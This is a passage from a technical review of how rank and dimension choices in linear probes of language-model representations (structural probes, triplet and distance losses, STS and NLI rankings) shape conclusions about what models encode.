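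With plain distances, by contrast, a chain of any length fits in one dimension, with its words at 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. But a centre with three leaves doesn't fit in any number of dimensions. Each leaf should be at distance 1 from the centre and distance 2 from the other leaves, so any two leaves must lie on opposite sides of the centre. The second and third leaves would then both be opposite the first, which puts them in the same place. The arrangement with the least squared error spaces the leaves evenly on a circle of radius 1.12 around the centre, so that they are 1.93 apart. This takes two dimensions, and adding more doesn't reduce the error. A sweep on this tree would therefore level off at k = 2, with some error left over, even if the network represented the tree perfectly.

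A probe may need fewer dimensions to get a high score than to get a low loss. If the four words of a chain lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, which takes one dimension, their squared distances are 1, 4 and 9, while the target distances are 1, 2 and 3. The regression loss is high, but the Spearman correlation is 1 because the distances are in the right order.

| Target | Dimensions needed for an exact fit |
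|---|---|
| Depth of each word in a tree, as squared length | 1 |
| Chain of n words, plain distances | 1 |
| Chain of n words, squared distances | n − 1 |
| Any tree of n words, squared distances | n − 1 |
| Centre with three leaves, plain distances | Impossible |
| Rated pairs that share no sentences | 1 |
| Triplets that share no sentences | 1 |

These figures assume that the probe can place each item anywhere. A linear map can't, because it applies the same transformation to every vector. For the last two rows, which resemble STS and much of NLI, a plateau well above 1 must therefore come from the vectors, the linear map or the training, not from the target.

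Triplets are much harder to satisfy when they compare the same items repeatedly. Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026) proved in *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* that accuracy can then drop almost to chance if the arrangement has too few dimensions. For every D of at least 240 and every ε above 0, there is a set of triplets that some arrangement in D dimensions satisfies completely, but no arrangement in cD dimensions or fewer satisfies more than a share of ½ + ε, where c is a constant less than 1 that depends on ε. Placing the items at random along a line already satisfies about half of the triplets, so an arrangement with too few dimensions may do hardly better than one that ignores the triplets.

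For n items, the proof draws a number of random triplets proportional to Dn, with n much larger than D². With this few comparisons, a circular contradiction is unlikely (a is closer to b than to c, c is closer to a than to b, and b is closer to c than to a). Some arrangement therefore satisfies them all, and the proof shows that D dimensions are enough for it. But an arrangement in k dimensions has only kn coordinates to adjust. If kn is far below the number of random comparisons, the arrangement can't satisfy many more than half of them.

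In a simulation, Arvanitakis and colleagues placed 1,000 random points on a sphere in 128 to 1,024 dimensions and took a million triplets from their distances. They then searched for new positions in 2 to 512 dimensions. When the new space had about 5% of the original dimensions, accuracy was roughly 72%, consistent with an approximate estimate from the theorem.

The upper limit on accuracy applies to linear probes too, since projecting the vectors is one way of arranging the items. But the theorem only shows that such sets of triplets exist. Human judgements are far more regular than random triplets, and in NLI most premises have only a few hypotheses of their own. The result matters most for datasets where people compare a fixed set of items many times. With such data, a sweep can be flat at low k because every value tried gives the probe too few dimensions, and a researcher who stops there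 could wrongly conclude that the representation lacks the property.

### Sweeps on grammar

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced the structural probe and ran the sweep that many later studies follow. For each sentence, their loss is

L = (1/n²) Σ | t(i, j) − ‖Mxᵢ − Mxⱼ‖² |

where n is the number of words, t(i, j) is the number of links between words i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs. They use squared distances because these consistently worked better in practice, which the tree construction helps to explain. They trained the probe on English newspaper text with hand-checked trees, using vectors from two sizes of BERT and from ELMo, an older network that reads text in both directions one word at a time.

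With a square M, the probe recovered 82.5% of the links from the best layer of the larger BERT, 79.8% from the smaller BERT and 77.0% from ELMo. It recovered 59.8% from a network with the same word vectors as ELMo but an untrained layer on top. As k increased, accuracy stopped rising at about 64 or 128 dimensions for all three trained models, whose vectors have 768 or 1,024 numbers.

Hewitt and Manning note "with curiosity" that the three models seem to need about the same rank, but they don't explain why. The target may be part of the reason, since all three probes had to reproduce the same trees. They computed distance correlations on sentences of 5 to 50 words, and fitting a 50-word tree exactly takes 49 dimensions, just below 64. This could be a coincidence, because the probes didn't fit the trees exactly and recovering links is easier than reproducing all distances. A simple test would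 be to repeat the sweep on sentences of at most ten words, whose trees need no more than nine dimensions. If performance levelled off at a much lower rank, the target would be the likelier explanation.

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, repeated the sweep on a BERT model trained on 104 languages. They probed 11 of these languages and again found no gain beyond about 64 or 128 dimensions out of 768. They conclude that the syntactic subspace is a small part of the representation. The agreement across languages fits this conclusion, but the probe's target could explain it equally well, because trees of the same size need the same number of dimensions in every language.

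Their transfer experiments are better evidence that the probe has found something in the network. A probe trained on ten of the languages and tested on the eleventh recovered 70.4% of the links on average, compared with 76.8% for a probe trained on the test language itself and about 55% for the better of two baselines for each language. Probes also tended to transfer better between languages whose subspaces were closer in angle. The target can't explain this because it fixes only the number of directions a probe needs.

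*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applies Hewitt and Manning's protocol to much newer large language models and still fixes the rank, k, at 64 for every layer. This setting should carry over reasonably well if the plateau comes mainly from the trees, but a new model needs a new sweep if the plateau comes from how BERT and ELMo store grammar.

### Searching for the smallest sufficient rank

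In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) explicitly searched for the smallest projection dimension k at which a probe's accuracy is within 0.05 of the best accuracy on the full vectors. They tried every k from 1 to 32 and then powers of two. They applied a small neural network, rather than a linear classifier, to the projected vectors because they wanted to know whether the information survives the projection in any form, however complicated. In principle, such a network could distinguish any number of classes on a single line by cutting it into intervals, so the number of classes does not require k to be greater than 1.

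They used the same newspaper text as Hewitt and Manning and three tasks: naming a word's part of speech (45 tags), naming the grammatical relation between two linked words (45 labels), and finding the word to which a given word is linked. Each task had a control version with arbitrary labels. Over three layers of ELMo and five of BERT, the smallest sufficient ranks were:

| Task | Real labels | Control labels |
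|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 4–10 | 26–256 |
| Grammatical relation | 3–6 | 24–512 |
| Finding the linked word | 11–21 | 7–23 |

For the first two tasks, the controls show that a low rank isn't automatic, because arbitrary labels force the probe to recognise individual words, which takes many more directions. The third task's control is an exception. Hernandez and Andreas suspect that it is too easy, because it has only three distinct labels and the neural network can memorise which word gets which. Controls can also guide the choice of k, and choosing k by selectivity has led to probes of rank 10.

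For BERT's eighth layer, the rank for finding the linked word is 13, far below the 64 or more of the structural probe, although both probes concern the links in a dependency tree. At least three differences between the studies would produce such a gap. Hernandez and Andreas accept 5 percentage points lower accuracy, their probe is non-linear, and it only has to find one link at a time, while the structural probe has to reproduce every distance in the sentence. Because the rank depends on these choices, neither number can be read as the number of dimensions BERT uses for syntax.

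Measuring the rank relative to the best accuracy can make a task look compact when the probe is bad at it. In BERT's last layer, the control for grammatical relations needs only 24 dimensions, compared with 256 in the first layers. But the probe's accuracy in the last layer is 20%, so there is little accuracy to preserve.

A smaller rank doesn't mean a better representation either. BERT's input vectors, which don't yet depend on context, give 81% accuracy on parts of speech with 4 dimensions, while the eighth layer gives 88% with 7. Ranking the layers by compactness would therefore put the input vectors ahead of the more accurate eighth layer.

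Hernandez and Andreas also tested whether these few directions correspond to a few individual neurons, meaning single entries of the vector. They mostly don't. When they could only keep or delete whole entries, they had to keep more than half to stay within the same tolerance. "Ten dimensions" here means ten weighted sums over many neurons.

### Letting training choose the rank

The orthogonal probe avoids a sweep. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, start from the fact that any matrix M is the product of a rotation, a separate stretch along each axis, and another rotation. The last rotation doesn't affect distances, so they drop it. The remaining rotation V and the list of stretch factors s give

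‖Mx − My‖² = ‖s ⊙ Vᵀ(x − y)‖²

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. This probe can express the same distances as the ordinary structural probe, and on dependency distances it had almost the same correlation (0.842 against 0.843). A penalty during training keeps V close to a rotation. Most stretch factors then shrink to zero without further encouragement, and the researchers count those above 0.0001.

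They ran the probe on the larger BERT, whose vectors have 1,024 entries. They used four structures: dependency trees, the hierarchy of word meanings in the database WordNet (where "dog" is below "animal"), the order of words in the sentence, and random trees. For each structure, one probe predicts the depth of every word and another predicts the distance between every pair of words. For word order, depth is the word's position in the sentence. They then added a second penalty that pushes stretch factors to zero. The table shows the results without this penalty and with it at a medium setting.

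| Target | Dimensions | Spearman | Dimensions with penalty | Spearman with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency depth | 137 | 0.858 | 2 | 0.832 |
| Dependency distance | 189 | 0.842 | 21 | 0.784 |
| Word-meaning depth | 19 | 0.884 | 11 | 0.852 |
| Word-meaning distance | 263 | 0.805 | 60 | 0.756 |
| Position in sentence | 20 | 0.983 | 6 | 0.981 |
| Distance in sentence | 98 | 0.979 | 14 | 0.975 |
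| Random depth | 259 | 0.128 | 1 | 0.011 |
| Random distance | 399 | 0.222 | 20 | 0.163 |

Without the penalty, 19 and 20 dimensions are enough for two of the depth tasks. Random trees take the most dimensions in both the depth and distance tasks. Limisiewicz and Mareček attribute this to the capacity that memorising requires.

The two rows on word order show most clearly that these counts depend on what the probe is trained to predict. The positions of two words determine the distance between them, yet the probe uses 20 dimensions for positions and 98 for distances. This difference is expected, because a position is one number, while squared distances along a chain of n words take n − 1 dimensions. In all four structures, distance takes more dimensions than depth.

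The penalty changes the counts even more. For dependency depth, it reduces the number of dimensions from 137 to 2, while the correlation falls by only 0.026. A weaker penalty gives 26 dimensions and a correlation of 0.856, practically the same as with no penalty. So most of the 137 dimensions were unnecessary, and training just happened to leave them in use. For dependency distance, the weaker penalty reduces the number of dimensions from 189 to 76 and the correlation by 0.007. This brings the number into Hewitt and Manning's range of 64 to 128.

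The researchers also randomly deleted some of the dimensions in use. Deleting half reduced the correlation from 0.805 to 0.722 for word-meaning distance and from 0.983 to 0.526 for position in the sentence. The 263 dimensions for word-meaning distance therefore overlap much more in what they contribute than the 20 for position do, a difference that counting the dimensions in use doesn't reveal.

### Sweeps on human judgements and described relations

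The choice of reference point matters as much as the tolerance. Qian, Figueroa and Skantze (2025), in *Representation of perceived prosodic similarity of conversational feedback*, studied short responses such as "yeah" and "okay". They played people three recordings of the same word and asked which two sounded most alike. They kept only the sets on which all three listeners agreed, 486 from recordings of a single speaker and 394 from telephone calls. They then used a triplet loss to train linear projections of vectors from four speech models, with 2 to 1,024 dimensions. The score is how often the most similar pair in the projected space matches the pair people chose, and guessing gives 33.3%.

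| Vectors | Single speaker, HuBERT | Telephone calls, wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1,024 dimensions, best layer | 72.63% | 65.48% |
| Projected to 16 dimensions | 74.90% | 68.86% |
| Best projection reported | 81.22% (1,024 dimensions) | 71.14% (512 dimensions) |

Qian and colleagues conclude that about 16 dimensions preserve the performance of the original vectors. That is correct, but more dimensions can improve the score further. With HuBERT, a projection that keeps all 1,024 dimensions scores 6 points higher than one with 16. So 16 dimensions are enough to match the unprojected vectors, but too few to match the best probe.

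The dataset is also small for such a fine comparison. Projecting to 16 dimensions beats the original HuBERT vectors by about 2.3 percentage points, or roughly 11 of the 486 sets. Even the matrix that projects to 16 dimensions has 16,384 entries, far more than the number of training examples.

Comparing a plateau with the target's own dimension can be more informative. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions such as "x is greater than z. z is less than y" and probed the vectors of the named items. The descriptions covered five kinds of structure: variables ordered by size, objects on a grid, interactions between people, family trees and metro maps. The polar probe is a linear map trained so that the distance between two projected items reflects how many steps separate them in the structure,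 and the direction from one to the other indicates the type of relation, such as "left of" or "above".

The loss for distances is 1 minus a smoothed Spearman correlation, so only the order of the distances matters. The centre and three leaves are then no longer a problem, because leaves spread around a circle are still further from each other than from the centre. The loss for directions compares cosines with targets of 1, 0 and −1.

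On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers tried probes with 2 to 1,024 dimensions. About 32 dimensions gave most of the achievable score in all five domains. For ordered variables, the score for relation type reached its maximum with just 2 dimensions.

An ordering of variables fits on a line and a grid fits on a plane, so these targets need only one or two dimensions. The result for relation type among variables is close to that minimum. Most other scores plateau at well above the number of dimensions the structure needs, so the extra dimensions must have another source. The model may store the positions of different items in somewhat different directions, in which case a single linear map would have to combine many of them. Training may also find a good map more easily when the map has more rows than it needs. The sweep doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but for objects on a grid, it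 does rule out the target's structure as the source of the extra dimensions.

However many dimensions it has, a flat space can't fit all the distances and directions of a family tree or metro map at once. The mother's father and the father's mother, for instance, are different people, but in a flat space the steps "mother" and "father" lead to the same point in either order. Scores for these two domains must therefore level off below perfect, even if the language model represents everything in the descriptions correctly.

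### Classifiers with a single output

Rank has no such meaning for a probe that answers a yes-or-no question with one score. Suppose the probe first projects a vector x to k dimensions and then takes a weighted sum with weights w. The score is

wᵀ(Mx) = (Mᵀw)ᵀx

and Mᵀw is a single vector with d entries. For example, let M have the rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and let the weights be 3 and −1. The score is 3(x₁ + 2x₃) − (x₂ + x₃) = 3x₁ − x₂ + 5x₃, which a plain linear probe with the weights (3, −1, 5) gives directly. Two linear maps through 16 dimensions can express exactly the same scores as one weighted sum, and so can two maps through 1 dimension or 1,000.

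The number of parameters is a misleading measure of which boundaries a probe can draw. For a model with vectors of 3,584 numbers, a plain linear probe has 3,584 weights. A version that passes through 16 dimensions has 57,360 but can't draw any additional boundaries.

Safety probes monitor a language model's internal vectors for things like false statements or harmful requests. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) tests them on seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using ten training sets, from 32 to a million labels. The probe had to tell true statements from false ones that differed only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "Marine Corps".

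The rank-16 probe's AUC was within 0.016 of the plain linear probe's at every model size and number of labels. With a million labels, the AUCs at ranks 4 and 64 were within 0.00002 of the AUC at rank 16. In 201 of the 210 comparisons between probes of these three ranks and the linear probe, the difference was within two standard errors, based on the variation between training runs.

Small differences can remain because splitting the weights changes the training even though it doesn't change what the probe can express. A common penalty is the sum of the squares of all weights. A single weight of 9 adds 81 to this penalty, but two successive weights of 3, which multiply an input by the same amount, add only 18. The penalty therefore steers training toward somewhat different solutions, which can matter when labels are scarce.

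With more than two classes, raising the rank of a linear classifier can help, but only up to C − 1 for C classes, because only the differences between its C scores affect the result. For 45 parts of speech the limit is 44, so a plateau at 44 would not be evidence about the network. Distance probes have no such limit, because they square each projected difference and add up the squares, and in general no smaller set of rows gives the same sum.

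## A comparison of language models that changes with loss and dimension

Nikolaev and Padó varied the language model, the layer, and the probe's dimension and loss in one study, so their tables show how much a ranking of models depends on the probe. Because the sentence vectors for each model and layer stay the same, any change in the ranking between two probes comes from the probes.

### The models and the grid

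Nikolaev and Padó compared three kinds of model. The encoder models were BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, each in a base and a large version. The causal models were GPT-2, OPT in seven sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and OpenLM Research's open reproductions of Meta's Llama in three sizes from 3 to 13 billion parameters. The third kind was T5, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Nikolaev and Padó used only the encoder, both from the original T5 and from a later series called T5-efficient. Running the largest models took a lot of compute, so some models are missing from some experiments.

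They averaged T5's tokens, as they did for the encoder models. The caption of their STS table for causal models also mentions averaged tokens, although they say they used the last token for those models. This is probably a copying error, since the caption nearly matches the encoder table's word for word, but anyone repeating the study should check the code.

For k, they used the powers of two from 2 to 512 and the full width of the model's vectors. They trained a separate matrix for every combination of model, layer and k. BERT-large has 24 layers, so with ten values of k it needed 240 matrices. On STS, they trained each matrix ten times from different random starting values and averaged the scores. They stopped training when ten passes through the 5,749 training pairs brought no improvement on the development set, or after 300 passes. On the much larger NLI datasets, they trained for five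 passes and report no repeated runs.

These models have long been superseded, so the study now matters more for its method than for its findings about any one model. Nobody appears to have repeated its grid of losses and dimensions on models from 2025 or 2026. Recent studies tend to vary only one of the two, or neither. Diego-Simón and colleagues varied the dimension with a single loss on a single model, and Sun and colleagues varied the size of a subspace for three chat models without comparing losses. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* holds both constant. *H-Probes* (2026), a study of tree structures in Qwen models, including some trained to reason, projects to five dimensions by default and fits distances by squared error. It is therefore unknown whether the ranking of current models would change with loss and dimension as much as the ranking of the older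 ones did.

### Rankings at the last layer

The table shows the STS results for the last layer of seven models. Each figure is the Spearman correlation between projected distances and human ratings, averaged over ten runs. BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, T5 and GPT-2 are the large versions.

| k | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA | T5 | GPT-2 | Llama 7B | OPT 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
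| 4 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 32 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 128 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 256 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 512 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
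| Full width | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Unprojected | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

BERT leads T5 by 0.71 to 0.45 at k = 64, but T5 leads BERT by 0.74 to 0.57 at k = 128. BERT also leads RoBERTa by 0.70 to 0.42 at k = 32 but trails it by 0.56 to 0.74 at k = 256. A researcher who tested only one of these dimensions could not tell from the results that the ranking depended on the dimension.

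With 2 or 4 dimensions, all three causal models score higher than BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and T5, but from 64 to 512 dimensions, all three score lower. Across the seven models, the rankings at 2 and 256 dimensions have a Spearman correlation of about −0.71, so models that score well with one probe tend to score badly with the other.

For nearly all pairs of models, which one leads depends on k. The seven models form 21 pairs, and in 18 of them each model leads the other by at least 0.05 at some value of k. BERT and ELECTRA are the only pair in which the same model, BERT, leads at every k.

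Most of these differences are too large to be noise. With 1,379 test pairs, the choice of test sentences gives correlations of this size a standard error of roughly 0.015 to 0.025. Smaller leads, such as GPT-2's at k = 16 (0.57, against 0.54 for Llama 7B and 0.53 for OPT 30B), could be chance. At k = 32, GPT-2 leads by 0.21, because the other two have dropped to 0.35 and it has not. GPT-2 drops to 0.33 at k = 64, and without a projection it comes last of the three, with 0.31 against 0.36 and 0.39 for the other two.

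The reversals come from sudden changes at different values of k. BERT loses 0.14 between 64 and 128 dimensions, while T5 gains 0.29. The two causal models with the widest vectors drop between 16 and 32 dimensions. Two models can swap ranks within one doubling of k, so a sweep in large steps can miss the point where they swap.

### The best setting for each model

If each model may use the layer and dimension that suit it best, the ranking on STS becomes much clearer. The paper's tables omit some layers, so these are the best scores among the layers shown:

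| Model | Best correlation | Layer | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.77 | 18, 20 and 22 of 24 | 64 or 128 |
| ELECTRA | 0.74 | 8 of 24 | 128 |
| T5 | 0.74 | 24 of 24 | 128 or 256 |
| BERT | 0.71 | 22 and 24 of 24 | 64 |
| Llama 7B | 0.58 | 11 of 32 | 16 |
| GPT-2 | 0.57 | 36 of 36 | 16 |
| OPT 30B | 0.56 | 48 of 48 | 8 |

The weakest of the first four is 0.13 ahead of the strongest causal model. Taking the best of so many settings inflates every score somewhat, but hardly enough to produce a gap this large. The gap doesn't hold for all causal models, though. Nikolaev and Padó found that the smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, did better than the larger ones and came close to T5.

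Pooling may also contribute to the gap, since the causal models had to rely on their last token. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* suggests this could matter.

The 2026 study scores the output of speech recognisers by the cosine between its sentence vector and that of the correct transcript, then compares those scores with human judgements. Scores based on plain or weighted averages over tokens consistently agreed well with the human judgements, and the choice of layer mattered a great deal. Nikolaev and Padó did not try averaging for causal models, so how much it would have changed their results is unknown.

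The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of k. ELECTRA scores as high as 0.74 at layer 8 but never exceeds 0.50 at its last layer, so a study that tuned k and always used the last layer would rank it below all three causal models. T5 reaches 0.74 only at its last layer. At layer 22 it never exceeds 0.37, and a study that used that layer instead would rank it below BERT at every dimension.

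The best layer also depends on the dimension. For Llama 7B, the best layer shown is the last one, 32, when k is 8 or less. It is layer 11 at k = 16 and 32, layer 8 at k = 128, layer 5 at k = 512 and layer 2 at the full width of 4,096. GPT-2 and OPT 30B shift in the same direction. At k = 128, GPT-2 does best at layer 3 and OPT 30B at layer 4, the earliest shown for each. A researcher using a small probe would conclude that Llama stores sentence meaning at the end of the network, but a large probe would suggest that it is near the beginning. Nikolaev and Padó's curves by layer don't show this shift, because they plot the best score over all dimensions at each layer.

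Probe results for newer models also depend on the layer. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares probes on the last layer with probes at 60% of the network's depth. On a task about the sentiment of financial news, the smallest of three Llama 3 models beats the largest at the last layer, 63.5% to 60.8%. At 60% depth, both do better and the gap almost closes, with 67.7% against 67.3%. But on an Italian legal task, the largest model scores 5.4 points lower at 60% depth than at the last layer.

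### Entailment under two losses

For NLI, the study compares losses as well as dimensions. The table lists the three best types of model for each dataset, each at its best size, layer and dimension.

| Dataset | Triplet loss | Cosine-pair loss |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | ELECTRA 0.939, RoBERTa 0.935, OPT 6.7B 0.929 | OPT 30B 0.773, Llama 7B 0.764, RoBERTa 0.743 |
| MNLI | RoBERTa 0.914, OPT 30B 0.908, ELECTRA 0.902 | OPT 30B 0.860, Llama 13B 0.856, ELECTRA 0.821 |
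| ANLI | OPT 30B 0.701, Llama 3B 0.675, ELECTRA 0.658 | Llama 13B 0.613, OPT 30B 0.609, ELECTRA 0.561 |

With the triplet loss, the encoder models ELECTRA and RoBERTa come first on SNLI and MNLI respectively. With the cosine loss on pairs, OPT 30B comes first on both datasets, and each encoder drops out of the top three model types on the dataset it had led. On MNLI, RoBERTa's lead of 0.006 over OPT becomes a deficit of at least 0.039.

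The triplet results are close to a tie, with the first and third types only 0.010 apart on SNLI and 0.012 apart on MNLI. ELECTRA's lead over RoBERTa on SNLI is about 13 of 3,247 triplets, within the sampling error. With cosine pairs, the corresponding gaps are 0.030 and 0.039, several times their standard errors. The evidence that causal models do better on pairs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that encoder models do better on triplets.

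Part of the compression is a ceiling effect, because models that all score above 0.9 have little room to differ. We can allow for this by comparing odds, the number of correct answers per error. On SNLI, the first type has about 1.18 times the odds of the third under both losses, so by this measure the triplets don't compress the differences between the leading models. On MNLI, the ratio is 1.15 with triplets and 1.34 with pairs, so the pairs separate the leading models more.

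Which dataset appears easier also changes with the loss. The best triplet accuracy is higher on SNLI than on MNLI (0.939 against 0.914), but the best pair accuracy is higher on MNLI (0.860 against 0.773). The two settings differ in more than their loss, so the loss alone may not explain these changes.

ANLI is difficult in both settings. T5-efficient never beats random guessing and the encoder models do so only sporadically, while Llama and OPT stay above 0.6 accuracy in both. With only 117 test triplets, the ranking of the top models means little. Their accuracies of 0.701, 0.675 and 0.658 correspond to 82, 79 and 77 correct triplets, and one standard error is about 5 triplets. Random guessing would get 71 or more right about 1% of the time, so a model tested in hundreds of settings should occasionally reach 0.6 by luck. The 2,132 test pairs are more informative. They put Llama 13B and OPT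 30B ahead of ELECTRA but don't separate the two.

The best dimension also changes with the loss, so it can't simply be the size of a semantic subspace. For OPT 30B, the best dimension is 8 on STS. On SNLI and MNLI, it is at least 128 with triplets but at most 16 with cosine pairs. Nikolaev and Padó see the difference between the two NLI losses as a sign of how much the details of a probing method affect its results.

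### Which conclusions hold under both losses

Some of Nikolaev and Padó's conclusions hold up well. ANLI is the hardest of the three datasets under both losses. ELECTRA gets worse in its upper layers on every task, and on STS its last layer scores at least 0.11 below its best layer at every dimension. They also conclude that no architecture is best for all purposes, which the NLI results support, and that the informativeness of a representation can be measured only for a particular task. The NLI results suggest that specifying the task isn't enough, since the leader on MNLI changes while the task stays the same.

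The conclusion that causal models can provide more informative vectors for NLI depends on the loss. It holds on all three datasets for cosine pairs but only on ANLI for triplets, and ANLI's test set is tiny. Even for pairs, architecture is hard to separate from size, because the leading causal models have between 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the encoder models have a few hundred million.

Nikolaev and Padó describe SNLI and MNLI as almost "solved" with most of the models. That description fits the triplet accuracies above 0.9, but not the pair accuracy on SNLI, which is 0.773 at best. The high triplet scores on SNLI may also depend heavily on individual words. The encoder models already reach about 0.93 in their lower layers, and Nikolaev and Padó point to the importance of lexical effects.

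The paper also reports that the most successful NLI model is almost always the largest in its class, but this conclusion fits one loss better than the other. Among the Llama and OPT entries in the table above, the largest model is best in five out of six cases with cosine pairs but only two out of four with triplets. The paper does note that the cosine setting needs the largest models. On STS, the smallest OPT model beats all the larger ones.

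Nikolaev and Padó warn that their results depend on design choices, and they describe their scores as lower bounds on how informative the vectors are. That is a safe reading of any single score, but lower bounds can't rank models. At k = 64, the last-layer results show that BERT's vectors support a correlation of at least 0.71 and T5's at least 0.45. Both statements remain true when T5 reaches 0.74 at k = 128. Concluding that BERT is better requires the assumption that the probe falls equally far short of what each model's vectors could support, which the table contradicts.

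### Classifier type and training data

Rankings are just as fragile with probes that predict labels instead of distances. In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) ranked seven sentence encoders (methods for turning a sentence into a vector), ranging from a plain average of word vectors to BERT. The nine English tasks included predicting a sentence's length and whether its subject and verb agree. For each task, the researchers trained four types of classifier on six amounts of data, from 2,000 to 100,000 examples, and checked whether the encoders' ranking stayed the same.

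The classifiers were logistic regression, a small neural network, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and naive Bayes, which treats each entry of the vector as independent evidence. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the encoders' scores in two settings, averaged over the tasks. The first row compares different amounts of data for the same classifier. Each of the other rows compares two classifiers across all combinations of data sizes.

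| Comparison | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, different data sizes | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression and neural network | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression and random forest | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression and naive Bayes | −0.11 | 0.15 |

If one of seven encoders moves from first place to fourth and the rest keep their order, the correlation is 0.79. Changing only the amount of data therefore reorders the encoders about that much on average, and switching to naive Bayes leaves little of the original order. The averages probably exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because the researchers counted a correlation as zero if its p-value was above 0.2, which with seven encoders means any correlation weaker than about 0.55.

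The pattern is consistent with how the classifiers use a vector's entries. Logistic regression and neural networks can combine all the entries into weighted sums. Naive Bayes treats each entry separately, and each split in a decision tree usually uses only one. The results of these last two classifiers therefore depend on whether an encoder stores a property in single entries or across many. Rotating an encoder's vectors would leave every distance and angle between them unchanged, but it could change the encoder's rank under naive Bayes.

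Eger and colleagues looked for the settings that agreed best with the majority ranking. Logistic regression with 10,000 examples came first, scoring 7.6 out of 9. The least stable data sizes were 2,000 and 100,000 examples, though 100,000 is the default in SentEval, a widely used toolkit for testing sentence vectors. The researchers warn against mistaking the "region of stability" for a region of truth. The majority ranking also depends on which classifiers are included. Logistic regression and neural networks behave alike, so including both gives their shared ranking extra weight.

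The balance of the labels can also affect how encoders compare. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* tests this in an appendix by making one label five or ten times as common as the other in four yes-or-no tasks. For two tasks, the encoders' scores still correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 with those from balanced data. For the other two, the correlation was typically zero.

The choice of classifier seems to matter less in more recent work on probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of input to such probes, including hidden vectors, attention patterns and output probabilities, on models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. On Qwen-3-8B, replacing a linear probe with a more complex one improved performance with weak inputs but made little difference with strong ones. Between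 128 and 256 labelled examples were enough for useful performance.

The test data changed the ranking more. Hidden vectors and attention patterns did best when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. On other datasets, their advantage shrank considerably, and several smaller inputs, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens, kept more of their performance. The more complex probes also generally did worse than linear ones on other datasets. Srey and colleagues suggest this is because the complex probes pick up patterns specific to the training dataset.

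## Finding out why a score falls when dimensions are added

The larger probes had access to everything the smaller ones had, despite the sudden drops in score that reversed the STS rankings. A probe with 1,024 rows can reproduce any probe with 64 by setting its other 960 rows to zero, which leaves every distance and cosine unchanged. So as the number of rows k grows, the lowest achievable training loss can't rise and the best achievable test score can't fall.

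If a test curve still falls as k grows, a better map exists at the larger k but training did not find it. Training may have stopped too early, which is an optimisation failure. Or it may have overfitted, finding a map that fits the training pairs better than the narrower map did but fits new pairs worse. With the distance-regression loss, training can also reduce the loss while making the order of the distances less accurate.

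At layer 20 of RoBERTa-large, for example, the correlation is 0.77 with 64 or 128 dimensions, 0.57 with 256 and 0.55 at the full width of 1,024. The vectors still contain the information behind the 0.77, so a fall like this has to come from how the researchers fitted the probe. Chi and colleagues reported a different result, that extra dimensions brought no further gain. A plateau like theirs may reflect the network or the target. Nikolaev and Padó nevertheless write that their own finding, that very high-dimensional subspaces lead to bad performance, is in line with the results of Chi and colleagues.

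### Full-width maps compared with no map

Nikolaev and Padó's tables also list scores for the unprojected vectors, which give some idea of how training changed the widest maps. The comparison below is an analysis of their published numbers, not a finding of their paper.

A wide random matrix hardly changes the relative sizes of distances. With k rows, the typical error in a distance is about 1/√(2k), which is 50% for k = 2, 9% for k = 64 and 2% for k = 1,024. An untrained full-width map therefore ranks sentence pairs in almost the same order as the original vectors do. If a trained full-width map also scores about the same as the unprojected vectors, training may have barely changed it.

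| Model and layer | Best projected score | Full width | Unprojected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 24 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 large, 36 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| RoBERTa-large, 20 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| T5-large, 24 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
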